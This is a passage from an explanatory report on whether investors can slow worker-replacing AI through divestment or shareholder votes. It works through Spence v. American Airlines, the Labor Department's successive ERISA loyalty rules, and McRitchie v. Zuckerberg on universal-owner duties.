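Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate the size of this effect, which depends on how much money belongs to investors who refuse to hold the shares, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. Large portfolios of "clean" and "dirty" shares behave so similarly that other investors readily swap one for the other. The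 estimated rise in the cost of capital is only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen think socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. When companies joined or left a large social index, their share prices and cost of capital hardly changed.

Other economists find larger effects. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* that index funds hold a company's shares at any price, so only the remaining active investors can buy what green investors sell, and they want a bigger discount to hold so many shares. In an example from an earlier presentation of the model, *The impact of green investors on stock prices*, green investors hold 30% of the market and gradually exclude the most polluting 10% of stocks. Those companies' share prices fall by 5.6% and their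 cost of capital rises by 20 basis points.

In *Climate Capitalists*, Huber and Gormsen (2025) studied companies' estimates of their own cost of capital. Since 2016, green firms' estimates have been about one percentage point lower than other firms', and some energy companies use a lower figure for their green divisions.

The table shows what each estimate would mean for a $1 billion project that previously had to earn 8%, or $80 million a year.

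| Source | What it measures | Difference in cost of capital | Difference in the profit required each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | Effect of current US divestment | 0.44 basis points | $44,000 |
| Earlier presentation of Cheng and colleagues' model | Effect if 30% of the market excludes the most polluting stocks | 20 basis points | $2 million |
| Oh and colleagues | Gap that firms perceive between green and other companies | 100 basis points | $10 million |

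These figures contradict each other less than they seem to. The second depends on assuming far more green money than Berk and van Binsbergen estimate for the United States. The third may partly reflect government policy, because officials became much more concerned about the climate at the same time as investors did. Economists have not settled whether green firms have a lower cost of capital. Gormsen, Huber and Oh report in *Climate Capitalists*, a set of slides on the same research, that 21% of academics think they do, 23% think they don't, and 55% are unsure. But none of this suggests that three funds selling $4 billion of shares had much effect on the oil industry, or that a few funds selling AI shares would save many jobs.

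Berk and van Binsbergen also doubt that withholding new money from a profitable project would achieve much, because plenty of other investors will provide it. This is a serious problem for any plan to deny AI companies capital, except perhaps in the case of long-term private loans. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend financing socially valuable projects that would otherwise lose money, but most pension trustees could hardly justify that to their members.

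They also recommend keeping or buying shares and using the votes, which is more realistic for a pension fund. This has its own legal risks when investors act together. Texas and other states have sued large asset managers for allegedly pressing coal companies to produce less. The three New York funds gave up their votes at the fossil fuel companies when they sold their shares, probably to investors who cared less about the climate.

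## Spence v. American Airlines: a retirement plan sued over its manager's votes

Members of a 401(k) plan, who bear its investment losses themselves, can sue more easily than New York City's teachers. In June 2023, Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the airline and the committee of executives that chose its 401(k) investments. By the time of the trial, his complaint was about how BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, voted the shares in the plan's funds, and no longer about which funds the committee had picked.

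The airline had one plan for pilots and another for its other employees. Together they had 116,812 members in 2022. According to the *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the plans held about $26 billion at the end of 2021, and BlackRock managed about $11 billion of their money a year later. Spence sued on behalf of nearly everyone who had belonged to either plan since June 2017.

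None of this money was in funds that advertised environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, as Ropes & Gray's *Practical Takeaways from Spence v. American Airlines, Inc. for ERISA Plan Fiduciaries* (2025) points out. Most of it was in ordinary index funds. Like most 401(k) plans, the airline's plan let its manager, BlackRock, vote its shares, because companies put thousands of questions to a shareholder vote each spring.

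Spence argued that BlackRock used these votes to pursue ESG goals at the members' expense. His main example was ExxonMobil's board election in May 2021. Engine No. 1, an activist investment firm that wanted Exxon to explore cleaner energy, proposed its own candidates, and three of them won. The judge found that none of the three would have won without BlackRock's 283 million shares. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, had told other chief executives in a 2018 letter that votes mattered more than before, because his firm's index funds could not sell companies it disapproved of.

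### Prudent but disloyal

Judge Reed O'Connor heard the case without a jury in June 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) describes him as a George W. Bush appointee who frequently rules for conservative litigants. On January 10, 2025, he ruled that the airline had met its duty of prudence but breached its duty of loyalty.

Prudence is judged against what other knowledgeable fiduciaries do, and the airline compared well. Its committee met at least quarterly and paid Aon, a consulting firm with more than 600 people researching investment managers, to monitor BlackRock. Spence could not name a committee that monitored its managers more closely, or one that had dropped BlackRock over the Exxon vote. His expert witness had once served on a 401(k) committee and could not recall it ever discussing a manager's votes. BlackRock also charged lower fees than the alternatives and earned returns at least as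 good.

The duty of loyalty depends on why a fiduciary acted, so the airline could not defend itself by pointing to what its peers did. O'Connor looked at the airline's business ties with BlackRock, which owned more than 5% of its shares and about $400 million of its debt. The airline's treasurer, who sat on the committee, testified that failing to show progress on ESG disclosure might make it harder to borrow from BlackRock. The committee's chair had called ESG investing a "worthy consideration" while acknowledging that such funds were known to perform poorly.

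One employee managed the airline's corporate relationship with BlackRock and also oversaw BlackRock's work for the plans. He described the relationship as "circular". BlackRock was supposed to confirm every quarter that it had followed its voting policy, but it did not do so regularly. The employee testified falsely that he had received the confirmations. The committee did not discuss BlackRock's votes until after Spence sued. Yet it knew how to deal with a conflict of interest, because it barred members from buying shares in KPMG, the plans' auditor.

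O'Connor concluded that the airline had let its own interests and BlackRock's interests affect how it ran the plans. In a statement reported by InvestmentNews, the airline said that it had never offered ESG options and that its committee had expressly rejected them.

### No damages, but an injunction

Spence sought nearly $16 million, according to Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al*. That was about $137 for each of the plans' members in 2022. O'Connor awarded nothing on September 30, 2025, because Spence had not shown that the breach cost the plans any money, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025).

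An index fund investor can rarely show this. Suppose the claims handler has her whole $110,000 in an index fund, Exxon makes up 1% of the index, and a vote lowers Exxon's share price by 2%. She loses $22, or 0.02% of her savings. The index falls by the same percentage, so the fund still matches its benchmark. She would have to prove what the fund would have been worth if BlackRock had voted the other way. She would also have to show a lasting loss, but Exxon's shares rebounded quickly after the 2021 vote. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that Spence would have struggled to show that any member had sold while the price was down.

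O'Connor still issued a permanent injunction, on the ground that courts may act to prevent further disloyalty even when nobody can measure the loss. Its main terms are these:

- The airline must not permit votes or other stewardship on the plans' behalf that pursue non-financial ends, including ESG goals.
- It must appoint at least two independent people to the committee for five years, with no ties to BlackRock, Aon or any other firm that serves the plans.
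- The committee must certify to members every year that managers invest only for "provable financial performance" and vote only to maximize long-term returns. It must also report the airline's financial ties to those managers.
- The airline must publish its own and its managers' memberships in ESG investor groups such as PRI.
- It may use a manager that owns 3% or more of its shares, or any of its debt, only if the people who handle that business relationship have no part in running the plans.

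The airline may therefore keep BlackRock's index funds. This weakens a warning that Hild (2025), head of the campaign group Consumers' Research, sent to the boards of Fortune 500 companies five days after the January ruling. He wrote that they might be breaching their duty by placing money in BlackRock funds.

The airline accepted much of the injunction but asked O'Connor to reconsider some of the wording. Its *Defendants' Motion for Reconsideration and to Alter or Amend the Final Judgment* (2025) proposed replacing "provable financial performance" with "financial risk/return criteria", so that managers could rely on forecasts. O'Connor refused on February 10, 2026, but he made the injunction easier to follow. According to *Spence v. American Airlines* (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026), the airline can comply by requiring its managers to certify their objectives each year, keeping a log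 of the certificates and hiring an outside consultant to review them. The certificates must still use the word "provable". O'Connor also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million in fees they had requested.

The airline seems not to have appealed within the 30 days normally allowed in a federal civil case. Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* lists no appeal, and its latest entry is the February order. Other courts do not have to follow O'Connor's reasoning, but Martin and colleagues describe his court as the only one to have ruled in substance on ESG investing under ERISA.

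### Can a careful process be disloyal?

The law firm Cohen & Buckmann asked in *Disloyal Not Imprudent* whether a fiduciary can be disloyal without being imprudent. In principle, it can. A committee could research five managers faultlessly, find them equally good, and then disloyally choose one because it lends money to the employer.

Another of O'Connor's reasons for separating the duties was that courts that judge prudence by industry practice cannot catch a fault the whole industry shares. A few managers dominate the retirement savings business, and BlackRock was one of the largest shareholders in Aon, the firm that was supposed to monitor it. He called loyalty "a critical backstop" in such an industry.

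This is a good defense of the legal distinction, but the facts fit it less well. Much of O'Connor's evidence of disloyalty is that the airline never questioned BlackRock's votes. By his own account, hardly any 401(k) committee did, presumably including those at companies that owed BlackRock nothing. Habit and low fees explain the airline's failure to question the votes about as well as its debts do. The finding would look weak without the treasurer's testimony about loans and the employee's false testimony, which are stronger evidence.

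In Law360's *American Airlines ESG Ruling Could Alter ERISA Landscape* (2024), lawyers from Mayer Brown, which later represented the airline, warned six months before O'Connor ruled that Spence's theory would make fiduciaries monitor every shareholder proposal and vote. Catholic University (2025) summarizes an article by Jack Yoest, one of its professors, which argues that the ruling punishes employers for what investment managers do for other clients. Both objections overstate what O'Connor required. BlackRock was voting shares in the funds that held the members' own savings, and O'Connor faulted the airline for taking no steps when it could have raised the subject at a meeting or asked Aon for an analysis.

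Victor Flatt, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told ESG Dive that O'Connor had presented legal questions, such as what counts as ESG investing, as findings of fact. The distinction would have mattered on appeal, because appeals judges defer to a trial judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law for themselves.

O'Connor's financial evidence against ESG is also weak. He noted that ESG funds had returned about 8% in 2023, compared with about 14% for two broad stock indexes. But the members owned funds that tracked broad indexes, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of BlackRock's votes. The major firms that advise investors on voting had also supported the Exxon challengers, which suggests that a manager could have had financial reasons to support them. His better point is that BlackRock never produced an analysis of those reasons, and the airline never asked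 for one.

### Applying the ruling to votes on AI and jobs

Managers can still consider workers under O'Connor's ruling, because his definition of ESG investing excludes considering a social issue purely as a means to a better return. He gave the example of an energy company that pays for social programs near its oil fields. An investor may favor the company for this if the spending reasonably lowers the risk of expropriation or labor strife, but not because the company owes something to the people who live there. The manager needs a "sound basis" for calling a reason financial.

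Imagine an insurer that plans to replace its claims department with AI and save $50 million a year in pay. Shareholders rarely vote directly on a plan like this, but they might vote on a proposal to stop it or against the directors behind it. The outcome under O'Connor's reasoning would depend on what the manager believed and could support:

| Vote | Manager's reason | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
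| For a report on AI and jobs | Investors need the figures to judge whether the savings are realistic | Allowed |
| For the same report | The staff deserve to know what will happen to them | Forbidden |
| Against the plan | The AI's errors would cost $60 million a year, more than the plan saves | Allowed, with evidence |
| Against the plan | The AI's errors would cost $20 million a year, and the layoffs are wrong | Forbidden |

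In the last row, the $20 million is a real financial concern, but the insurer would still be $30 million a year better off with the plan. O'Connor considered a similar case in which a manager opposes a very profitable increase in oil production, mainly for the climate but also for some financial benefit. He held that the mixed motive made it ESG investing. A manager that pressed an AI company to sell less software that replaces workers would find its conduct even harder to defend, because O'Connor thought it made no economic sense for a shareholder to push Microsoft to sell less software.

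The second row shows how the ruling changes the legal risk of voting. Under O'Connor's approach, a bad motive can be enough for liability, even without a proven loss. The airline won on the question of losses and still faced $4.6 million in legal fees and a permanent injunction. This weakens the reason voting had looked safer than refusing to invest, which was that any loss from a vote is so hard to prove.

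A manager might also argue that the insurer's plan would hurt other companies in the portfolio, because dismissed staff spend less. O'Connor compared the Exxon vote only with Exxon's own profits. The argument fits better with the injunction, which tells managers to maximize the returns on members' "investments", since these include every company in their funds. But the other companies' losses would rarely exceed the insurer's gain. If the dismissed staff cut their spending by the full $50 million, and other companies would have made 20 cents of profit on each dollar, those companies lose $10 million in profit. A fund that owns the same fraction of every company, including the insurer, still gains, because the insurer's profits rise by $30 million. A manager who cared about the workers' welfare would count the whole $50 million in lost wages, but O'Connor's reading of loyalty rules that out.

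To defend a vote against the plan, a manager would need an analysis written before the vote. It should estimate the savings and the cost of errors, severance and disputes, give evidence for each figure, and explain how the vote would improve returns. The manager's public statements should agree with this analysis, because O'Connor used Fink's letters about contributing to society as evidence of BlackRock's motives. The retirement plan's committee would need the manager's certificate and minutes showing that someone had asked about the vote. Most of the estimates would be forecasts, because investors have little history showing how companies fare after replacing whole departments. The injunction's wording helps the manager here, because it requires "provable" performance only for investment objectives, not for votes.

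The reasoning about conflicts could sometimes help workers. The executives who decide to replace the claims handler's department may also sit on the committee that oversees her 401(k). If they pressed the plan's investment manager to vote against a report on the layoffs because the report would embarrass the company, they would be using her savings to serve her employer. A manager that backed the insurer's directors to win its retirement plan as a client would also be disloyal.

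### BlackRock's retreat

BlackRock began backing away from ESG voting before Spence sued. In February 2022 it warned its shareholders that disagreement over ESG could harm its reputation and business. It has since introduced a program that gives investors a say in how it casts their votes. In February 2024, eleven months before the ruling, it left Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses large polluters to cut emissions. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas attributed the retreat largely to Texas and other states, which had threatened to withdraw their pension money.

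The ruling therefore cannot have started the retreat, though it may discourage BlackRock from reversing it. The fall in support for AI proposals since 2024 has several other possible causes. The ruling's clearest effect is on paperwork. In Bloomberg Government's *Airline ESG Ruling Imperils Work of BlackRock, 401(k) Managers*, a commentator named Perkinson suggested that retirement committees might check more carefully how managers document their voting decisions. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* (2025) adds that opponents of ESG now know they can change a company's policies through the courts without winning damages.

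Asset managers can avoid such lawsuits by voting with company management. O'Connor suggested that the airline could have reviewed the votes BlackRock cast against management's recommendations. A committee that followed this suggestion would question a manager who opposed the insurer's plan but not one who supported it without analysis, although both owe members the same duty.

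## The US Labor Department's rule on what retirement fiduciaries may consider

O'Connor's injunction binds only one airline, but in November 2026 the US Labor Department proposed a regulation that would hold every retirement plan under ERISA to much the same standard, both when choosing investments and when voting shares. It would also abolish a rule that has let fiduciaries consider effects on jobs, within narrow limits, since 1994.

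Poindexter (2026) points out in *Fiduciary Liability Insurance After the Exclusive Purpose Rule* that ERISA's wording on loyalty and prudence has not changed since 1974. The department keeps reinterpreting it, however. This rule is its third rewrite of the regulation in seven years.

### Job creation as a tiebreaker

The 1994 bulletin dealt with "economically targeted investments", which fiduciaries choose partly for their collateral benefits, meaning good effects other than the return to the fund, such as new jobs or affordable housing. Fiduciaries could choose such an investment if they expected it to earn as much as the alternatives at similar risk. Lawyers call this a tiebreaker, because collateral benefits can decide between financially equal investments but cannot make up for a lower return.

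Suppose a plan has $10 million to invest in one of two property funds. Both are expected to earn 6% at the same risk, but one will employ 200 of the plan's members. The trustees could choose that fund because of the jobs. If they expected it to earn 5.9%, the jobs could no longer justify the choice, even though the difference is only $10,000 a year.

Later administrations alternately tightened and loosened the test. In the 2008 guidance that Webber criticizes, the department told fiduciaries who used the tiebreaker to keep a written record showing that the investments were equal. In 2015 the department withdrew that guidance and restored the 1994 position. In 2018 it warned fiduciaries not to be too quick to treat ESG factors as financially relevant.

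### The 2020 and 2022 rules

The first Trump administration turned this guidance into a regulation in November 2020. The rule required fiduciaries to base investment decisions on pecuniary factors, meaning those they expected to materially affect an investment's risk or return.

The 2020 rule kept a tiebreaker, although people often describe it as pecuniary-only. When financial factors alone could not separate two investments, the fiduciary could use a non-financial factor to choose between them. She then had to record why the financial factors were not enough, how the investments compared, and how the deciding factor fit the members' interest in their retirement income.

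The rule was stricter about default funds, which receive the savings of employees who don't choose a fund. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, a fund could not be the default if its goals or main strategy included a non-pecuniary factor. A fund that avoided automation companies for the workers' sake could not have been the default, even if it had earned more than other funds.

The Biden administration declined to enforce the 2020 rule and replaced it in November 2022. Under the new rule, the economic effects of climate change and other ESG factors could be relevant to risk and return. The rule also dropped the special restriction on default funds and loosened the test for a tie, so that investments had only to "equally serve" the plan's financial interests rather than be indistinguishable. An AI fund with a high expected return and large swings in value is easy to tell apart from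 a steadier fund with a lower expected return, but a committee might reasonably think the two would serve the plan equally well. It could then choose between them based on the effect on members' jobs. Reg Compliance Watch's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* describes the 2022 rule as allowing economically targeted investments selected partly for benefits apart from the return, in terms that recall 1994.

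The 2022 rule's participant preference provision also let a committee consider members' wishes when it built a 401(k) menu, as long as each fund on the menu was prudent. The department justified this partly on financial grounds, because members who like their choices may save more. If the claims handler raised her contribution from 4% to 6% of her $55,000 salary because the plan offered a fund she approved of, she would save another $1,100 a year.

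### The states' lawsuit

Twenty-five states sued in a Texas federal court in January 2023 to block the 2022 rule. Two months later Congress voted to rescind it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House, but President Biden vetoed the measure (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*).

Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk upheld the rule in September 2023. He relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024, and the appeals court sent the case back to him. In February 2025 he upheld the rule a second time, without deferring to the department. The states appealed again, but in May 2025 the department, by then under President Trump again, told the appeals court that it would stop defending the rule and replace it.

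The end of *Chevron* also weakens whatever the department does next, because courts need not defer to either the Biden or the Trump administration's reading of ERISA.

### The November 2026 proposal

The department announced its proposal on November 23, 2026, and published it in the Federal Register the next day under RIN 1210-AC37. Comments close on January 25, 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

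The proposal opens with a duty of loyalty that requires fiduciaries to act solely in the interest of members and beneficiaries, and only to provide for their retirement income and financial benefits. The 2022 rule told fiduciaries not to "subordinate" those interests to other objectives, which left room for secondary objectives that the proposed wording excludes.

The proposed rule would remove both the tiebreaker and the participant preference provision. According to AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), an automated summary of the Federal Register text, the department considers them inconsistent with the best reading of ERISA and easy to misuse, since fiduciaries could use them to disguise personal preferences. Fiduciaries could not consider factors collateral to members' financial interests at any stage of choosing an investment,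 or begin the process with a purpose other than the plan's financial task. The same standard would apply to default funds.

This would affect how a committee words its first question. Suppose the claims handler's 401(k) committee asks its consultant which technology funds back companies that replace insurance staff, then studies only those funds for signs of overpricing. Even if the study were excellent, the committee would have chosen the funds for a collateral reason. It would have complied if it had asked which technology funds looked overpriced and ended up with the same funds.

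The loyalty standard would also apply to shareholder votes, the written policies that guide them, and talks with company management. The department says investors have used these votes, policies and talks to press ESG and diversity goals on companies. Under the standard, a union plan covered by ERISA could support a report on AI and jobs only for financial reasons, as in *Spence*.

The rule gives so much attention to shareholder votes partly because of Executive Order 14366, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order mainly concerns proxy advisors, the firms that recommend how investors should vote, and accuses the two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, of putting political agendas ahead of returns. It directed the Labor Department to strengthen the fiduciary standards for ERISA plans.

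In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act, which would write a pecuniary-only test into ERISA. A later administration could not undo that by regulation. The bill is milder than the department's proposal in that it keeps the documented tiebreaker from 2020. The proposal would be the first version of this policy since 1994 without a tiebreaker.

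### How much money the proposal could move

The Labor Department's proposal would not ban ESG funds outright or immediately change existing accounts, International Business Times' *Trump Moves To Rewrite 401(k) Investment Rules. ESG Considerations Face New Restrictions* (2026) reports. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, overstates the proposal by writing that it would prohibit 401(k) plans from considering ESG factors. A fiduciary could still choose an ESG fund on its financial merits. But when asked how often such a fund would be appropriate, a department official told reporters "very rarely", according to Almazora.

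Only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, and those funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. The department estimates that its proposal would shift more than $15 billion out of ESG investments, roughly half of what ERISA plans hold in them. ERISA plans have well over $10 trillion in total, so this is less than 0.15% of their money.

The effect on AI companies would be smaller still. ESG funds mostly screen for things like emissions or weapons, not for the replacement of workers, and many hold shares in the largest AI companies. Nearly all 401(k) savings would stay in the same ordinary funds.

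The Department of Labor's March 2026 proposal on private assets, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), could matter more to AI companies looking for new money. If the department adopts both rules, a committee could claim a safe harbor for its prudence when it adds a private AI fund after a careful review. It would breach its duty of loyalty if it rejected the same fund to protect jobs.

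### The financial reading of ERISA

The strongest authority for the department's position is *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer*. Fifth Third, a bank, matched its employees' retirement contributions with its own shares, which fell by 74% between July 2007 and September 2009. Former employees sued the plan's fiduciaries for keeping the shares. The fiduciaries argued that the plan had a second purpose, employee ownership, and that courts should therefore presume they had acted prudently.

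In a unanimous opinion by Justice Breyer, the Supreme Court limited "benefits" to the financial kind that trustees who manage investments typically try to secure. The word does not cover "nonpecuniary benefits like those supposed to arise from employee ownership of employer stock."

This fits the department's reading well, but the case was not about wages, which are pecuniary just as pensions are. The claims handler's salary falls outside Breyer's definition only because investment trustees don't typically try to secure salaries. The proposed loyalty statement would probably exclude the salary too, since "retirement income and financial benefits" most naturally means benefits from the plan.

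The law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff supply much of the theory. In *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), they distinguish two practices, both called ESG investing. Risk-return ESG uses environmental or social information to find better investments. Collateral benefits ESG is meant to help third parties or satisfy the trustee's own conscience. A trustee who avoids an AI company because its software wrongly rejects insurance claims and will attract lawsuits is practicing risk-return ESG. If she avoids it because claims handlers will lose their jobs, she is practicing collateral benefits ESG. On their account, a trustee may practice risk-return ESG if she reasonably expects it to improve returns and has no other motive.

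They add that an honest analysis can favor the companies that ESG investors dislike. If other investors have underestimated how much an insurer will save by dismissing its claims staff, a trustee who closely studies how it treats workers may conclude that she should buy the insurer's stock.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also reject the tiebreaker. Trust law forbids mixed motives even when they do no visible harm, because a court can rarely tell whether a trustee really found two investments equal or called them equal for convenience. If two investments really are equally good, a trustee can usually buy some of each and be better diversified.

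Their scheme fits the claims handler awkwardly because she is a beneficiary, not a third party. To exclude her job, the law must consider her interests as a saver but not as a worker. Webber objects to this division, and neither *Dudenhoeffer* nor the argument against mixed motives fully answers his objection.

### Objections to the proposal

Investors who favor ESG have attacked the proposal mainly on financial grounds. As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026) argues that a long-term investor needs to know how companies are preparing for climate change and a changing workforce. The group, which files shareholder proposals, accepts that the rule is not a categorical ban but argues that removing any mention of ESG factors and examining votes more closely will deter committees from choosing funds that are good investments.

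The department's forecast that half the money would leave these funds supports this. If the proposal only stopped fiduciaries from choosing funds for the wrong reasons, the forecast would imply that they had invested half the money for those reasons. Fiduciaries' fear of being sued explains the figure at least as well.

The performance figures that both sides cite are less useful, because they depend heavily on how oil and technology shares did in the period measured. As You Sow points to a University of Waterloo study of twelve technology companies' retirement plans, in which portfolios without fossil fuels returned 8.9% more over ten years. Almazora cites a Morgan Stanley analysis in which sustainable funds returned a median 4.9% in the first half of 2026, against 4% for traditional funds. O'Connor's figures for 2023 showed the opposite. The legal scholars Quinn Curtis, Jill Fisch and Adriana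 Robertson provided better evidence in *Do ESG Mutual Funds Deliver on Their Promises?* (2021). They found that ESG funds neither cost more nor performed worse than comparable funds, and saw no reason for regulators to single them out.

The department's argument is about fiduciaries' motives, so it doesn't depend on ESG funds performing badly; a disloyal choice can still turn out well. The Investment Company Institute, which represents asset managers, welcomed the proposal as a way of "preserving neutrality".

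A harder objection concerns real ties, where two funds are equally good and the plan has room for only one. Under the proposal, the committee could apparently toss a coin, but it could not choose a fund because it keeps the plan's members in work. Members gain nothing financially from this restriction when the tie is real. The best defense is that the ban stops committees from inventing ties in other cases. That is plausible, but the 2020 rule required written reasons to prevent the same problem, and nobody has shown that this requirement failed.

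Bureaucracy Times criticizes the department for saying that it merely clarifies what loyalty "is and has always been". By presenting a change as a restatement, the department avoids defending it as a new policy. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the department's 32 years of allowing tiebreakers and with Kacsmaryk's second ruling.

### Three reasons to leave out a worker-replacing AI fund

Suppose the claims handler's 401(k) committee is considering a fund that invests in companies whose software replaces office staff. The committee might leave the fund off the menu because the shares are overpriced, because the companies' success would damage members' other investments, or because members would lose their jobs.

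| Reason for leaving the fund out | 2020 rule | 2022 rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares are overpriced | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It would damage members' other investments | Allowed with evidence | Allowed with evidence | Probably allowed with evidence |
| It threatens jobs, and another fund is just as good financially | Allowed if financial factors cannot separate the funds, with written reasons | Allowed | Forbidden |
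| It threatens jobs, and the other fund is worse financially | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under all three rules, a committee may keep AI shares off the menu if its actual reason is that it expects their price to fall, whatever its views on automation.

Damage to other investments is also a financial reason, but a poor one for refusing to buy. Suppose AI succeeds, the AI fund doubles, and the claims handler's other investments fall by 5%. If she had put $5,500 of her $110,000 into the AI fund, she would end up with $110,275, compared with $104,775 if she had kept that $5,500 in cash. Her plan could not have prevented the damage by refusing to buy, because one plan's money makes almost no difference to whether AI succeeds. A committee that feared this outcome would therefore have a financial reason to offer the fund as protection.

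The rules differ only on jobs, and only when the funds are tied. A committee might argue that jobs are a financial matter by pointing to lost contributions, as Webber does. If the claims handler and her employer together put 9% of her pay into the plan, her account misses out on $4,950 in contributions each year after she loses her job. Those contributions are for her retirement, so they are closer than wages to what *Dudenhoeffer* protects. But the committee almost certainly could not show that leaving the fund off one company's menu made her job safer.

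The 2022 tiebreaker stays in force until the department issues a final rule, but relying on it already carries some risk because members generally have up to six years to sue under ERISA. Poindexter expects lawsuits in 2027 or 2028 over decisions made in 2023, arguing that the statute always required what the newest rule requires. He writes for a blog that sells fiduciary insurance, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the department does claim to be restating what loyalty has always meant, which would help those plaintiffs. A committee that relies on the tiebreaker today to exclude an AI fund for its members' sake might later have to defend that decision under a rule that did not exist at the time.

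## McRitchie v. Zuckerberg and the universal owner argument

Damage to members' other investments is a poor reason to leave an AI fund off a retirement menu, but it might be a better reason for a shareholder vote against layoffs. In the earlier example, the insurer gained more from replacing its claims department than supermarkets and other companies lost from the staff's reduced spending. If those companies lost more than the insurer gained, trustees could vote against the layoffs purely to protect returns, without putting members' jobs ahead of their pensions.

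### Investors who own a slice of everything

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that it owns a share of the whole economy. James Hawley and Andrew Williams popularized the idea in their 2000 book *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*. Suppose a factory saves $10 million a year by dumping waste that costs other companies $30 million to clean up. A founder whose whole fortune is in the factory gains from the dumping, but a pension fund that owns 1% of every company gains $100,000 on the factory and loses $300,000 on the others. The fund should therefore want the dumping to stop, even if the factory's shares fall.

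A negative externality is a cost that a company imposes on others. *Externalities and the common owner*, by the law professor Madison Condon, uses the idea to explain why large investors press oil companies to cut emissions, even though shareholders supposedly want only profit. Shell, for example, pledged in 2018 to halve its carbon footprint by 2050. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon calls for "systematic stewardship". He wants investors to use their shareholder rights to reduce risks to the whole market, because they can't diversify those risks away, even if some of their companies would earn less.

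*Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* treats public pension funds as the standard example of universal owners and finds that index fund managers such as BlackRock fit the idea less well. Supporters of the idea still expect a lot from index funds because, as Roberto Tallarita put it in ProMarket (2022), they "hold the entire economy".

In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) expects index funds to do little about climate change, for three reasons. Most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds have little power over them. Index funds also bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change. Finally, one manager runs dozens of funds whose interests conflict. A manager that sacrificed oil profits to benefit its broad market fund would hurt the investors in its energy fund, to whom it also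 owes a duty.

All of this applies to AI. Founders control the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and some of the leading AI developers have been private companies. A manager running both a technology fund and a broad market fund would face the same conflict over a vote to slow automation.

Gosling (2025), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, proposes that universal owner theory justifies pursuing a goal only if achieving it would maximize the value of a diversified portfolio and investors could bring it about. It is uncertain whether the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C meets either condition. For automation, the first condition is the harder one to meet, because the companies that replace workers make money by doing so.

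### McRitchie's case against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a well-known filer of shareholder proposals, tried to turn the universal owner argument into a legal duty for company directors. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to protect the market as a whole, supported his lawsuit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

McRitchie's complaint accused Meta's directors of raising Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy. It drew on leaked internal documents, including research linking Instagram to worse body image among teenage girls. In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back shares, while its board cited $5 billion of spending on safety.

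Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie argued that directors, who owe duties to stockholders, must therefore serve them as owners of the whole market. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, owned about $67.6 billion in Meta shares and controlled a majority of the votes. McRitchie saw this as a conflict of interest and wanted the court to require the directors to prove that their decisions were fair to diversified investors.

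According to the law firm Kramer Levin, Meta answered that directors may consider wider interests but have no obligation to protect stockholders' investments in other companies. Laster (2024), the judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, agreed, holding that directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to that company and its stockholders as investors in that company. No earlier Delaware court had needed to say so, because everyone had taken it for granted.

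Delaware Supreme Court precedent was enough to decide the case, but Laster also rejected McRitchie's reasons for changing the law. He relied partly on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who describe a "dark side" to serving diversified investors. A company that expands production and cuts prices hurts its competitors. An investor who owns shares in all of them might prefer that every company produce less and charge more, which would leave customers worse off.

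Laster took externalities seriously but thought governments should deal with them through regulation and taxes. He wrote that asking state corporate law to do more is "to pick the wrong tool for the job". Delaware has about a million people, and a company that disliked its rules could incorporate in another state.

He also pointed out that companies can adopt McRitchie's model voluntarily. A company's charter could limit it to businesses that don't profit at the expense of the economy as a whole, or state that directors owe their duties to stockholders as diversified investors. Hardly any public company seems to want this. In 2021, The Shareholder Commons filed fifteen proposals asking companies to become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests. Most of the proposals received 2% to 3% of the vote.

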